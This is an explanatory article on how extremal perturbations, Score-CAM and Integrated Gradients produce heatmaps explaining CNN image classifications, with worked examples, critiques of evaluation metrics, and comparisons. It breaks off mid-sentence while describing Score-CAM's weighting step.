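# How Extremal Perturbations, Score-CAM and Integrated Gradients explain image classifiers, and how they compare

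## What does a heatmap over an image say about a CNN's decision?

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a number for each class on a fixed list, such as "tiger cat" or "bull mastiff". For most of the 2010s, the standard design was the convolutional neural network (CNN), which learns millions of weights from labelled photographs. People can learn very little by reading these weights, so when a CNN labels a photograph "cow", they don't know whether it responded to the animal or the grass under it.

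A common way to investigate a CNN's decision is to lay a heatmap over the image, with warm colours on the parts that mattered most to it. Integrated Gradients (2017), extremal perturbations (2019) and Score-CAM (2019) all produce such heatmaps, and papers that propose newer methods often run them for comparison. The three methods work very differently, and "mattered" means something different for each, which is easy to miss when their heatmaps appear side by side in a figure.

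### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph typically enters a CNN as 224 × 224 pixels with three numbers each (red, green and blue), or about 150,000 numbers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters, each a block of learned weights, over this grid. At every position, the layer multiplies each filter's weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and sets negative totals to zero, a step called ReLU. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020), a guide for newcomers, also describes max-pooling, a common step that shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

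Each filter produces a two-dimensional grid of numbers, called an *activation map*, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs and zeros where it does not. Each map is one *channel* of the layer. Filters in the next layer run over these maps instead of pixels, so they can respond to combinations of patterns. Channels in early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, while those in later layers tend to respond to things like ears or wheels.

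The last convolutional layer of VGG16, a CNN used throughout this literature, produces 512 activation maps of 14 × 14 cells. The layers after it combine these maps into one number per class and don't preserve where features were in the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) therefore takes its heatmaps from the last convolutional layer, which offers the best compromise between abstract features and spatial detail. The heatmaps are still coarse, because each of the 196 cells stands for a patch of 16 × 16 pixels.

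The number that comes out for a class is its *class score*, and there are two versions of it. The raw value is the *logit*, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the logits into *probabilities* that sum to one. If S(c) is the logit of class c, its probability is

P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(k)), with the sum running over all classes k.

The difference between logits and probabilities matters for explanations. Suppose a network has three classes, with logits of 4 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for car. The probability of dog is 71%. If covering the cat lowers its logit to 1, the probability of dog rises to 91%, although the dog logit is still 4. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits because a procedure that raises a class's probability can succeed just by lowering the other classes' logits. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019),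 in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, also use the logit, while Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define Integrated Gradients for an output between 0 and 1. Networks that may assign several labels to one photograph often replace softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each logit into a probability separately, so one class's logit doesn't affect another's probability.

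The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel's value changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. If the gradient of the dog logit with respect to one red value is 0.02, then raising that value by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.002. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 150,000 gradients in a single backward pass through the network.

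For a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, these slopes are the weights, and they are the same for every image. A CNN is far from linear, but Simonyan and colleagues treat it as roughly linear for images very close to a given photograph. This is sound for tiny changes, but removing the dog from the picture is a large change, and the slopes at the original photograph can be a poor guide to how the score would respond.

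### One photograph, three questions

An *attribution map* is a heatmap that gives each pixel or region a score for its importance to one output of the network. It is specific to one image, one network and one class. The map should change when the class does, but with some methods it hardly changes. Selvaraju and colleagues showed this with a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. Guided backpropagation, a modified form of the gradient, gave nearly the same map for both animals.

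*Score-CAM* (Wang et al., 2019) uses a similar photograph. VGG16 gave it a probability of 49.6% for "bull mastiff" and 0.2% for "tiger cat". We can ask at least three sensible questions about the 49.6%.

Extremal perturbations look for a small region of the image that is enough to produce the class score. The method uses a *mask*, which assigns each pixel a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the pixel to keep. Pixels at 1 stay sharp and pixels at 0 become heavily blurred. The method searches for the smallest mask that keeps the class score above a chosen threshold, which Fong and colleagues normally set at the logit of the untouched photograph. For the bull mastiff, the result might be a tight patch around the head, which would mean that the head is sufficient but not that the network ignored the rest of the dog.

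Score-CAM estimates which of the network's internal features contribute to a class score. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the photograph, uses it as a mask, runs the masked photograph through the network and weights the map according to the resulting class score. The heatmap is the weighted sum of these maps. Wang and colleagues obtained separate heatmaps for the dog and the cat, even though the network gave the cat almost no probability.

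Integrated Gradients divides the score among the pixels by comparing the photograph with a *reference input*, an image that stands for the absence of information and is usually plain black. It gives every pixel a positive or negative share of the difference in score between the two images. The shares add up to that difference, a property called *completeness*. If the black image scores close to zero for "bull mastiff", the shares in this example sum to about 0.496.

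These answers can differ without any of them being wrong. Suppose a network gives a dog the full score of 1 when its head, its body or both are visible. The smallest sufficient region is then whichever of the two is smaller. In the simplest version of this case, where the score rises with head plus body until it reaches 1, Integrated Gradients attributes half the score to each. A reader who thought both maps measured the same thing would wrongly conclude that one of the methods had failed.

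Surveys group these methods in similar ways. In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation*, Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2020) place extremal perturbations among the perturbation-based methods, which alter the image and observe how the output changes. They place Score-CAM among the methods that combine activation maps, and Integrated Gradients among those that use backpropagated gradients. The categories overlap, since Score-CAM builds its map from activation maps but gets its weights by masking the image. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) therefore describes it as a partial bridge to perturbation testing.

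### Agreement with a person and agreement with the network

One way to judge a heatmap is to have a person draw a box or outline around the dog and check whether the heat falls inside it. This measures *localisation*. A map can also be judged on *faithfulness*, which is how well it reflects what the network relies on. The usual tests for faithfulness alter the highlighted pixels and record how the class score changes.

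The two can differ because networks use backgrounds as well as objects. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured how much networks rely on backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds, with the classes merged into nine broad groups. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 82.3% of the composites correctly when the new background came from a photograph of the same class, and 76.3% when it came from a random class. The gap was larger, between 13 and 22 percentage points, for networks trained on the paper's own nine-class dataset. For about 35% of the test images, those networks needed the background to get the class right.

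A faithful map should highlight pixels outside the object when the classifier relied on them. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a car on a road. If the road helped to produce the label "car", a map that highlights the road is correct, but it scores lower when compared with a box around the car. Sundararajan and colleagues saw the same problem in an image of a cabbage butterfly, where Integrated Gradients also highlighted pixels on the leaf beneath it.

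The problem is worse in medical images, because doctors outline the disease, but the signs that reveal it may lie just outside the outline. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) tested heatmaps in *SVD-Fusion CAM* on brain scans with two kinds of tumour of roughly similar size. With their own method, the typical map had 4.2 times as much of its heat inside the outline as expected by chance for meningiomas, which have sharp edges, but only 1.7 times as much for gliomas, which spread into surrounding tissue. They suggest that the classifier may use swelling around the glioma, outside the outline. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and a poor map would also produce a low number.

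A heatmap can also highlight the right object when the network relies on a shortcut. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and their heatmaps showed that it used faces and hairstyles. In its training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Adding male nurses and female doctors raised accuracy on new images from 82% to 90%. Those heatmaps would have passed a test of whether they fell inside a box around the person, since faces and hair lie inside it, but the test would not have revealed the shortcut.

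Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence that localisation and faithfulness can change separately in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained a ResNet-50 on brain scans twice, once normally and once with an extra objective that rewards heatmaps for staying consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. With the extra objective, the hottest point of the heatmap fell on the tumour in 36% of cases instead of 27%. Of three faithfulness measures, one improved, one got worse and one did not change. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed, and the faithfulness differences were about as large as the spread between test folds. That is too little evidence to say that faithfulness fell, but the results do show that better localisation is not proof of better faithfulness.

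Papers use inconsistent names for these metrics. Sattarzadeh and colleagues call what are essentially localisation and faithfulness metrics "ground truth-based" and "model truth-based". *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists deletion and insertion, two standard faithfulness tests, under "localization metrics". The meaning of a claim that a method "localises better" therefore depends on which metric was computed.

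### The usual comparison methods and test beds

Three other methods often appear in results tables. The *plain gradient*, from Simonyan and colleagues, colours each pixel by the size of the class score's slope with respect to that pixel. *Grad-CAM*, from Selvaraju and colleagues, adds up weighted activation maps as Score-CAM does, but takes the weights from gradients. *RISE*, from Petsiuk and colleagues, applies thousands of random masks to the image, one at a time, and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score of the masked image.

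Most of the comparisons use the same few datasets. The version of ImageNet used for the annual recognition challenge has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, usually with one label per photograph. The PASCAL VOC 2007 test set has 4,952 photographs and 20 classes, and the COCO 2014 validation set has 40,504 photographs and 80 classes. VOC and COCO photographs often contain several kinds of object, which makes them a harder test of whether a map highlights the class in question.

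The networks are nearly always VGG16, a plain chain of 16 layers with learned weights, and ResNet-50, which has 50 such layers and shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output. Both designs are old, but they remain in use partly because a new method can be compared fairly with published scores only if it runs on the same network and the same images. Petsiuk and colleagues give this reason for their own choice on VOC and COCO. Fong and colleagues also released a software library, TorchRay, which later researchers have used to get trained versions of both networks.

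The word "baseline" has two meanings in these papers. Selvaraju and colleagues use it for a rival method when they write that Grad-CAM "outperforms baselines", while Sundararajan and colleagues use "baseline input" for the black image from which Integrated Gradients starts. Both senses can occur in the same paper, sometimes on the same page. From here on, *comparison method* means a rival in a results table, and *reference input* means the starting image.

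## How do extremal perturbations find the smallest region that preserves a class score?

Extremal perturbations, introduced in 2019, revise an earlier method from *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017). That method searched for small regions that matter to a class score by adjusting a mask over the image. It used gradient descent, which changes the mask in many small steps, each in the direction that most improves an objective. Extremal perturbations also use gradient descent, but with a new objective, because the old one produced masks that were hard to compare with each other.

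### The trouble with the 2017 objective

Let x be the photograph, m a mask, and m ⊗ x the photograph after the mask has blurred it. Φ is the class score. As Fong and colleagues restate it, the 2017 method looks for the mask with the highest value of

Φ(m ⊗ x) − λ · area(m) − β · roughness(m).

Area is the sum of the mask's values, so the second term favours masks that keep little of the image. Roughness is large when neighbouring pixels have very different mask values. The user picks the weights λ and β.

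The roughness penalty is used because an unrestricted search tends to find masks that depend on quirks of the network. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the search lowered the score with a mask that put swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, the mask put sharp artefacts in the sky and left the pole it should have deleted intact. To discourage such masks, they also built each mask from a coarse 28 × 28 grid and shifted it by a few pixels at random during the search.

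The penalties create another problem, because there is no natural way to weight area and roughness against the class score. Suppose one mask keeps 10% of the image and gives a logit of 15, while another keeps 30% and gives 20. If we ignore roughness, a penalty of 0.2 per percentage point of area gives the larger mask the higher total, 14 to 13. A penalty of 0.3 gives the smaller mask the higher total, 12 to 11, although the network hasn't changed. Some masks are never selected, whatever the penalty. For example, a 20% mask with a logit of 16 would have a lower total than the 10% mask whenever the penalty is above 0.1, and a lower total than the 30% mask whenever it is below 0.4.

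In practice, the weights vary a lot. Fong and Vedaldi used an area weight ten times larger for their localisation tests than for their pictures. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2019) optimised the same kind of objective with a different search procedure. Its best weights were 100 times those that worked best for the 2017 procedure on the same network.

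### The best mask of each size

Fong and colleagues drop the area penalty and fix the area instead. Their definition has two parts:

m_a = the smooth mask of area a with the highest Φ(m ⊗ x)

a\* = the smallest a for which Φ(m_a ⊗ x) ≥ Φ₀

Here a is a share of the image and Φ₀ is the threshold score. The extremal perturbation is the mask of area a\*. The user still has to choose Φ₀, but it is in units of the class score and is easy to interpret. If the two masks in the example above are the best of their sizes, and no other size does better, a threshold of 15 selects the 10% mask and a threshold of 20 selects the 30% mask.

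In one example, Fong and colleagues used a mask that kept only about 15% of a porcupine photograph, and the porcupine logit was already higher than for the whole photograph. This can happen because other parts of the image may lower the logit. When they instead blurred the selected region and kept the rest, a region covering about 20% of the image was enough to lower the logit to roughly its value for a fully blurred image.

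Those two tests correspond to two versions of the method. The *preservation* version, which Fong and colleagues use for most of their pictures, maximises Φ(m ⊗ x), the score when only the selected region is sharp. The *deletion* version minimises Φ((1 − m) ⊗ x), the score when that region is blurred. A *hybrid* version maximises the first score minus the second.

The preservation and deletion versions can pick out different regions. The network from the previous section gives a dog its full score when either the head or the body is visible, so preservation returns whichever part is smaller, while deletion has to blur both. If the full score required both parts, preservation would have to keep both, but deletion could blur just one.

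*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that deletion generally gives sparser explanations, since destroying the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than preserving it. One possible reason is that networks often need to see several parts at once. Deletion masks may also lower the score by damaging shapes. Qi and colleagues suspect that a mask can lower the score for "daddy longlegs" just by breaking each of the animal's legs, which gives little evidence of which parts of the animal matter.

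### From a coarse grid to a smooth mask

The search adjusts a coarse grid of numbers between 0 and 1 instead of adjusting each pixel's mask value separately. It then expands this grid into a full-size mask. In the TorchRay library's implementation, Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, grid cells are 7 pixels apart, so a 224 × 224 photograph has 32 × 32 cells.

The obvious way to expand the grid smoothly is ordinary convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. This dilutes the mask. With weights in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0), and no pixel stays fully sharp. Fong and colleagues use *max-convolution* instead:

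m(u) = the largest value of k(u − v) · g(v) over all grid cells v

g(v) is the number in cell v, and k is a kernel that equals 1 at distance zero and decreases with distance. Each pixel takes the largest single contribution instead of an average. With kernel values of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, the same row becomes (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), so the centre stays at 1 and the edges still slope.

Max-convolution limits how steep a mask can be. If the kernel k never changes by more than K per pixel of distance (it is "Lipschitz with constant K"), neither does the mask. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi prove this lemma in *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*. If pixel u has a higher mask value than pixel u′, and v is the cell that determined the value at u, then that value is k(u − v) · g(v). The same cell also contributes to u′, so the mask value there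 is at least k(u′ − v) · g(v). Since g(v) is at most 1, the two mask values differ by no more than k(u − v) and k(u′ − v) do, which is at most K times the distance between the pixels.

The paper's formula for the kernel contains a misprint. Both the preprint and the conference version give exp(max(0, z − 1)² / 4), where z is a scaled distance. That function grows with distance and reaches 2.7 at z = 3, although the text around it describes a kernel that is flat in the centre and then decays. The code has the missing minus sign, and different constants:

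k(z) = exp(−2 · max(0, z − 0.5)²)

With the default kernel size of 21 pixels, k stays at 1 for the first 10.5 pixels and falls to 0.61 at 21 pixels. Its steepest slope is about 0.058 per pixel, so a mask made by exact max-convolution with this kernel over the whole image would need at least 17 pixels to go from fully blurred to fully sharp. This strongly restricts the mask on a photograph 224 pixels wide, because thin structures such as a spider's legs are much narrower than 17 pixels.

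An exact maximum is awkward for gradient descent because only the cell with the largest contribution receives a gradient. Fong and colleagues therefore use a smooth maximum, which weights each contribution f in proportion to exp(f / T) and averages them, with 1/T set to about 20. For contributions of 1 and 0.9, the result is 0.988 instead of 1, and both cells receive some gradient. The lemma assumes an exact maximum, so it holds only approximately for the masks that the search produces.

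### Blurring the image and holding the area fixed

The mask then sets the strength of the blur at each pixel. In the default code, the strongest blur is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 20 pixels. Computing a blur for every pixel at every step would be slow, so the code prepares eight copies of the photograph in advance, from sharp to fully blurred. At each pixel, it mixes the two copies whose blurs are closest to the one the mask sets. For a mask value of 0.5, it mixes the copies blurred with standard deviations of 11.4 and 8.6 pixels.

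To hold the area fixed, the method sorts the mask's values from lowest to highest and compares them with a template. For an area a, the template is a row of zeros followed by ones, with the ones making up a fraction a of the row. The *area loss* is the sum of the squared differences between the sorted values and the template.

Take a mask with five pixels, (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0), and a target area of 0.4. Two of the five pixels should be on, so the template is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The sorted mask is (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9), and the loss is

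0² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.10.

The mask's values add up to 2, which is 40% of five, so a penalty on total area alone would be zero, even though no pixel is fully on and two are slightly on. The sorted version also pushes the values towards 0 and 1. For example, a mask with 0.4 everywhere has the same total area but a loss of 1.20 under it.

Gradient descent needs to know how the loss changes with each pixel. It still works with sorting because sorting only rearranges the values, so the software can send each gradient back to the pixel its value came from. In the five-pixel example, the area loss raises 0.9 and 0.8 and lowers 0.1 and 0.2. The class score affects the same pixels at the same time, so a pixel that starts outside the selected region can still end up with a higher value than one inside it.

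Each step of the search improves Φ(m ⊗ x) − λ · (area loss). This brings back a weight λ, but Fong and colleagues argue that it does little harm because they make it so large that the mask has to match the target almost exactly. They start it at 300 and double it after one third and two thirds of the steps. The code uses the mean of the squared differences, not the sum, and multiplies the weight by 1.0035 at every step, so it reaches about 4,900 over the default 800 steps. At the start, having 1% of the sorted values completely wrong lowers the objective by as much as a 3-point drop in the logit would. By the end, the same error lowers it by 49 points, which is more than the entire porcupine logit.

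A smooth mask never matches the template perfectly, because the mask has sloping edges and the template has none. Fong and colleagues consider this mismatch useful because it is smaller for masks with short boundaries, which tend to be compact.

For their pictures, Fong and colleagues ran VGG16 on ImageNet validation photographs. They ran a separate search for each of six areas (5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), starting from a mask of all ones and taking 1,600 steps. They then picked the smallest area that reached the threshold. The code leaves that selection to the user and by default searches for only a 10% mask. It returns the best 10% mask it can find, whether or not that mask preserves the class score.

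The resulting mask is nearly binary, so it has no single highest point. To get one for the pointing game, a localisation test, Fong and colleagues added up the masks for four small areas and blurred the sum. They call these preservation masks in the preprint and hybrid masks in the conference paper, and they report different scores in each.

### Is there really no smaller region?

Fong and colleagues write that, because the mask is extremal, "any smaller mask does not result in an equally large response". This is true of smooth masks if the search tries every area and finds the true maximum for each. If a smaller smooth mask reached the threshold, the best mask of that size would reach it too, and a\* would have been smaller. The experiments don't meet these conditions on the search, and the argument doesn't cover masks that aren't smooth.

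The region found is the smallest only among the mask shapes that the method allows. Extremal perturbations are restricted to smooth masks, and a rougher mask might do just as well with less area by keeping a few scattered patches. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for a single closed outline around a centre point, described by a handful of numbers. If a network needs two objects at opposite ends of a photograph, a single outline has to include the space between them, while a smooth mask can keep two separate patches. The paper also allows several outlines, but reports that elongated objects remain difficult.

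It is also doubtful that gradient descent finds the true maximum. The best evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, who compared plain gradient descent with their own search procedure on the 2017 objective, using the same weights on VGG19. Their procedure ended with a total loss 10% to 33% lower at all three settings they tried, so plain gradient descent had missed better masks each time. The 2019 objective is different and may be easier to optimise, but it is also searched by gradient descent, and Fong and colleagues report no check that the search reaches the maximum. If the search falls short at 10%, the method can report 20% when a 10% region would have been enough.

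Because only six areas are tested, the reported area is rounded up. The porcupine's score reaches the threshold at about 15%, which is not on the list, so the reported area would be 20%. The error can be larger above 20%, where the next area on the list is 40%. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) avoids this error by training a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and a requested area and returns the mask value. This one network can produce masks of any size, and the method then searches for the smallest sufficient one.

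In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) let the search adjust the area along with the mask. This removes the list of areas and the sorting, but it brings back a penalty weight on area, which they set to 2, and the problem of choosing how heavily to weigh area against the class score. They claim only that a region is sufficient given what replaces the rest of the image, and the same limit applies to extremal perturbations. A heavily blurred meadow is still green, and a network may use that colour when it recognises a cow from the head alone. A different replacement, such as black, could give a different smallest region.

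A mask that reaches the threshold shows that its region is sufficient when the rest of the image is blurred, and anyone can confirm this by running the masked photograph through the network. The evidence that no smaller region would suffice is much weaker, so a\* is best read as an upper limit on the smallest sufficient area.

Fong and colleagues also compare their masks with masks from 2017 on about 60 photographs. The older masks sometimes miss the object or look speckled, and they always form one connected patch, while the newer ones can pick out several animals separately. The newer masks look clearly better, though some of the differences may come from the networks, since the older masks explain GoogLeNet and the newer ones explain VGG16.

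### Does the score rise as the region grows?

The method finds the best mask for each area, so it can also show how a class score increases with mask area. In Fong and colleagues' examples, a 5% mask often covers a distinctive part, such as an elephant's tusk or a banjo's fretboard, and larger masks include more of the object.

They tested whether, for areas below a\*, the best mask of a larger area always scores at least as high as the best mask of a smaller one. This held for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, and they conclude that networks mostly accumulate evidence steadily. The restriction to areas below a\* is necessary because a mask of the whole image gives exactly the original score. If a smaller mask scores higher than that, as with the porcupine, the score must fall at some point as the area grows.

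The test is easier to pass than it may appear from the figure. If it used the same six areas, an image with an a\* of 5% or 10% has at most one smaller area, so it passes automatically because there is nothing to compare. An image with an a\* of 20% needs only one comparison, between 5% and 10%, to come out right. In Fong and colleagues' supplementary gallery of early validation images, about a third have an a\* of 5% or 10%, and nearly half have 20%. The result therefore rests on one comparison or none for most images, though it is still evidence that larger masks usually score higher.

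### Selecting channels instead of pixels

Fong and colleagues also apply this method to an intermediate layer of the network, looking for the smallest set of channels that preserves the class score. They switch off whole channels instead of blurring pixels. The mask has one value per channel, which multiplies that channel's activation map. Channels have no spatial neighbours, so the mask needs no smoothing, and the area loss controls how many channels stay on.

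They tried this on a layer of GoogLeNet with 528 channels, testing 21 channel counts from 1 to 528. For a photograph of a Leonberger dog, 25 channels were enough to reach the original logit. The number varied widely between photographs. A honeycomb needed 1 channel, and a fireboat needed 100.

One channel out of 528 can keep the "honeycomb" logit above the threshold, but the threshold applies only to that logit. Switching off the other channels also removes whatever counted against "honeycomb", and it may leave another class with an even higher logit, so the network's top label could change while the honeycomb logit stays above the threshold. The same can happen when the mask is applied to pixels. The Facebook code has an optional objective that deals with this by subtracting the highest logit among the other classes, but the default doesn't use it.

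Channel numbers alone mean little to a person, so Fong and colleagues visualize the selected channels. They sum the channels' activation maps into a heatmap, and they use *feature inversion* to generate an image whose activations resemble those left after masking. Comparing inversions made with and without the mask shows which visual features the selected channels carry. They also average the channel masks over all validation images of a class to find its most important channel, such as channel 466 for chickadees and channel 124 for African elephants.

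### Other searches and other kinds of "minimal"

Qi and colleagues' I-GOS (Integrated-Gradients Optimized Saliency) predates extremal perturbations by a few months. It keeps the 2017 deletion objective, with its area and roughness penalties, but changes how the search chooses each step. Following the ordinary gradient can leave the search at a mask that no small change improves, although a much better mask exists elsewhere. A fully blurred image almost always has a low class score, so I-GOS takes about 20 points on the straight line between the current mask and the mask that blurs the whole image, and averages the gradients of the class score at those points. The average points more directly towards masks that lower the score a lot, while the penalties keep the search from blurring everything.

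Each step takes more computation this way, so I-GOS also tries a large step first and shrinks it until the objective improves enough. It needed 13 steps on average, while Qi and colleagues allowed the 2017 method up to 500. They couldn't prove that I-GOS converges, and they note that it sometimes stops at a local optimum, so it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible mask. It also tends to do badly when the network is wrong or gives the class a probability below 1%. I-GOS keeps masks small by penalizing their area, and their size depends on the penalty's weight.

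Other researchers define "minimal" without measuring area. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) defines a sufficient explanation as a set of pixels that preserves the classification when no strict subset does. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) applies the same idea to small patches of an image, blurring the rest, and requires at least 90% of the original score. The smallest region that preserves the classification always meets this definition, because no smaller region preserves it, but a region can meet the definition without being the smallest. For example, if a dog's head covers 10% of a photograph and its body 25%, and either one is enough, both can be minimal in this sense even though the body is larger. One photograph can have many such sets, and the 2025 method collects as many as it can find, whereas an extremal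 perturbation shows just one.

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker property that is easier to check. It looks for a set of activation maps in the last convolutional layer that preserves the network's top label when all other maps are set to zero. The set is *1-minimal* if removing any single map would change the label. A 1-minimal set need not be the smallest, and finding the smallest is computationally intractable in general. When maps interact, a 1-minimal set can contain two maps that could be removed together without changing the label, even though removing either one alone would change it.

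To find such a set, they use *delta debugging*, a method programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program to the part that causes the crash. Suppose a layer has eight maps and the label depends on maps 2 and 4. The procedure switches off maps 1 to 4, and the label changes, so it restores them. It switches off maps 5 to 8, and the label stays the same, so it discards them. Switching off maps 1 and 2 changes the label, as does switching off maps 3 and 4, so it tries single maps and discards map 1, then map 3. Removing map 2 or map 4 now changes the label, so it stops.

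For networks such as ResNet-50, where each map adds a separate amount to every logit, Khadka and colleagues use a shortcut that tests each map only once. They claim the same guarantee for it as for the full procedure, but this fails when some maps count against the label. Suppose three maps change the top label's lead over its only rival by +1, +2 and −2.5, for a total lead of 0.5. Removing the first map would make the lead negative, so the shortcut keeps it. It keeps the second for the same reason and discards the third, which raises the lead to 3. The first map is now unnecessary, because the second alone gives a lead of 2, but the shortcut doesn't retest it. The full procedure would retest the first map and remove it.

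DD-CAM ranked first in 15 of 18 faithfulness comparisons with other methods that combine activation maps, including Score-CAM, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks. Khadka and colleagues didn't compare it with extremal perturbations, and a direct comparison would be hard because DD-CAM minimises the number of maps, not the area of the image region. It draws its heatmap by weighting each remaining map by how much the logit falls when that map is removed, then summing the maps and enlarging the result to the size of the photograph. A single map can cover a large part of the image, and DD-CAM doesn't test whether the highlighted pixels alone would preserve the label.

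## How does Score-CAM weight a network's activation maps without gradients?

Extremal perturbations have to search for a mask, while Score-CAM uses the network's own activation maps as masks and weights them by the resulting class scores. The heatmap has the same form as in two older methods, CAM and Grad-CAM:

heatmap = ReLU(Σ α_k · A_k), with the sum running over all channels k

A_k is the activation map of channel k, and α_k is its weight for the chosen class. The three methods differ in how they set α_k.

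### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced class activation mapping (CAM) in 2016 for networks with a particular kind of ending. These networks average each of the last activation maps over all its cells, a step called global average pooling, and a single linear layer turns the averages into logits. If each map has Z cells, and w_k is the linear layer's weight from channel k to the class, then, apart from a constant,

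logit = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_ij A_k(i, j) = (1/Z) Σ_ij [Σ_k w_k · A_k(i, j)].

The second form reorders the sums so that the square brackets give a value for each cell (i, j). CAM draws these values as a heatmap, so α_k = w_k. Suppose a cell has an activation of 4 in a channel for fur, whose weight for "dog" is 2, and an activation of 3 in a channel for wheels, whose weight is −1. The cell's value for "dog" is 8 − 3 = 5. The average of these values over all cells is the logit. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *FD-CAM*, note that the original CAM had no ReLU. Wang and colleagues include one in their definition of CAM. The ReLU hides the cells that count against the class, so the heatmap may no longer average to the logit.

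ResNet-50 ends in this way, but VGG16 has three fully connected layers after its last activation maps, so no single weight links a channel to a class. Using CAM on VGG16 would require replacing those layers and retraining the network.

Grad-CAM removes this restriction by taking the weights from gradients. With S as the class's logit,

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S / ∂A_k(i, j).

In ResNet-50, the gradient of the logit is w_k/Z at every cell of map k, so the average gradient is also w_k/Z. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore CAM's weights divided by a constant Z (49 for maps of 7 × 7 cells), and the two heatmaps look the same apart from the ReLU. In VGG16, the gradients can differ from cell to cell, and averaging them loses information. For example, a map with a gradient of +0.02 in half its cells and −0.02 in the other half gets a weight of zero.

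### Two complaints about gradients

Wang and colleagues' first criticism of gradient-based weights is *saturation*. In the earlier example, the dog score is head plus body, capped at 1. When both are fully visible, weakening either one slightly leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero and Grad-CAM gives neither feature any weight, although the network relied on them. Masking avoids this because the head alone scores 1, as does the body alone.

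Probabilities can saturate too. The slope of a probability P with respect to its own logit is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at P = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at P = 0.99. Selvaraju and colleagues avoided this form of saturation by using gradients of the logit in Grad-CAM.

Wang and colleagues' second complaint is *false confidence*, where a map has a high Grad-CAM weight but raises the class score only slightly when used as a mask. In their example, three maps had Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The map with the highest weight, which covered the head, raised the score the least. They suggest this may happen because Grad-CAM averages the gradients or because gradients vanish inside the network.

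This is weak evidence against Grad-CAM, because it comes from one photograph and compares different quantities. A Grad-CAM weight measures how much the class score changes per unit of activation, so a map's contribution also depends on how strong its activations are. The masking test discards that strength by stretching every map to the same range. A mask that keeps only a head also hides more of the photograph than a broad mask does, which alone could explain the low score. The example shows that the two measures can disagree, but not which one is wrong.

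### Every activation map becomes a mask

Score-CAM works as follows:

1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the activation maps of one convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the photograph.
3. Rescale each enlarged map to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting its minimum and dividing by its range. Call the result H_k.
4. Multiply the photograph by H_k, pixel by pixel, run the result through the network and record the class score.
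5. Turn the scores into weights α_k.
6. Add up the weighted activation maps, apply ReLU and enlarge the total to the size of the photograph.

Score-CAM is similar to RISE, but it gets its masks from the network instead of drawing them at random, so it needs far fewer.

Score-CAM still needs one forward pass per channel. VGG16 requires 512 passes for the masked photographs, one for the activation maps and one for a reference input if the weights use it. The last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so it needs about four times as many passes. The passes are independent, so a graphics card can process them in batches. In *Group-CAM*, Zhang, Rao and Yang (2021) measured an average of 2.46 seconds per photograph for Score-CAM, 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM and 38 seconds for RISE on the same card. Score-CAM's speed is practical for a single photograph, but 50,000 validation images would take about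 34 hours.

Steps 3 and 6 are poorly matched because the masks in step 3 all have the same range, but the original maps added up in step 6 don't. If one map peaks at 20 with a weight of 0.3, and another peaks at 2 with a weight of 0.9, they contribute up to 6 and 1.8 to the heatmap. The first map dominates even though it did worse as a mask.

### The definition and the algorithm give different weights

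Wang and colleagues define a map's weight as the increase in class score over a reference input X₀:

α_k = f(X ∘ H_k) − f(X₀)

Here f is the class score, X is the photograph and ∘ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A map gets a negative weight if its masked photograph scores lower than the reference input.

The algorithm printed in the same paper adds a step. If s_k is the difference above, the weight becomes

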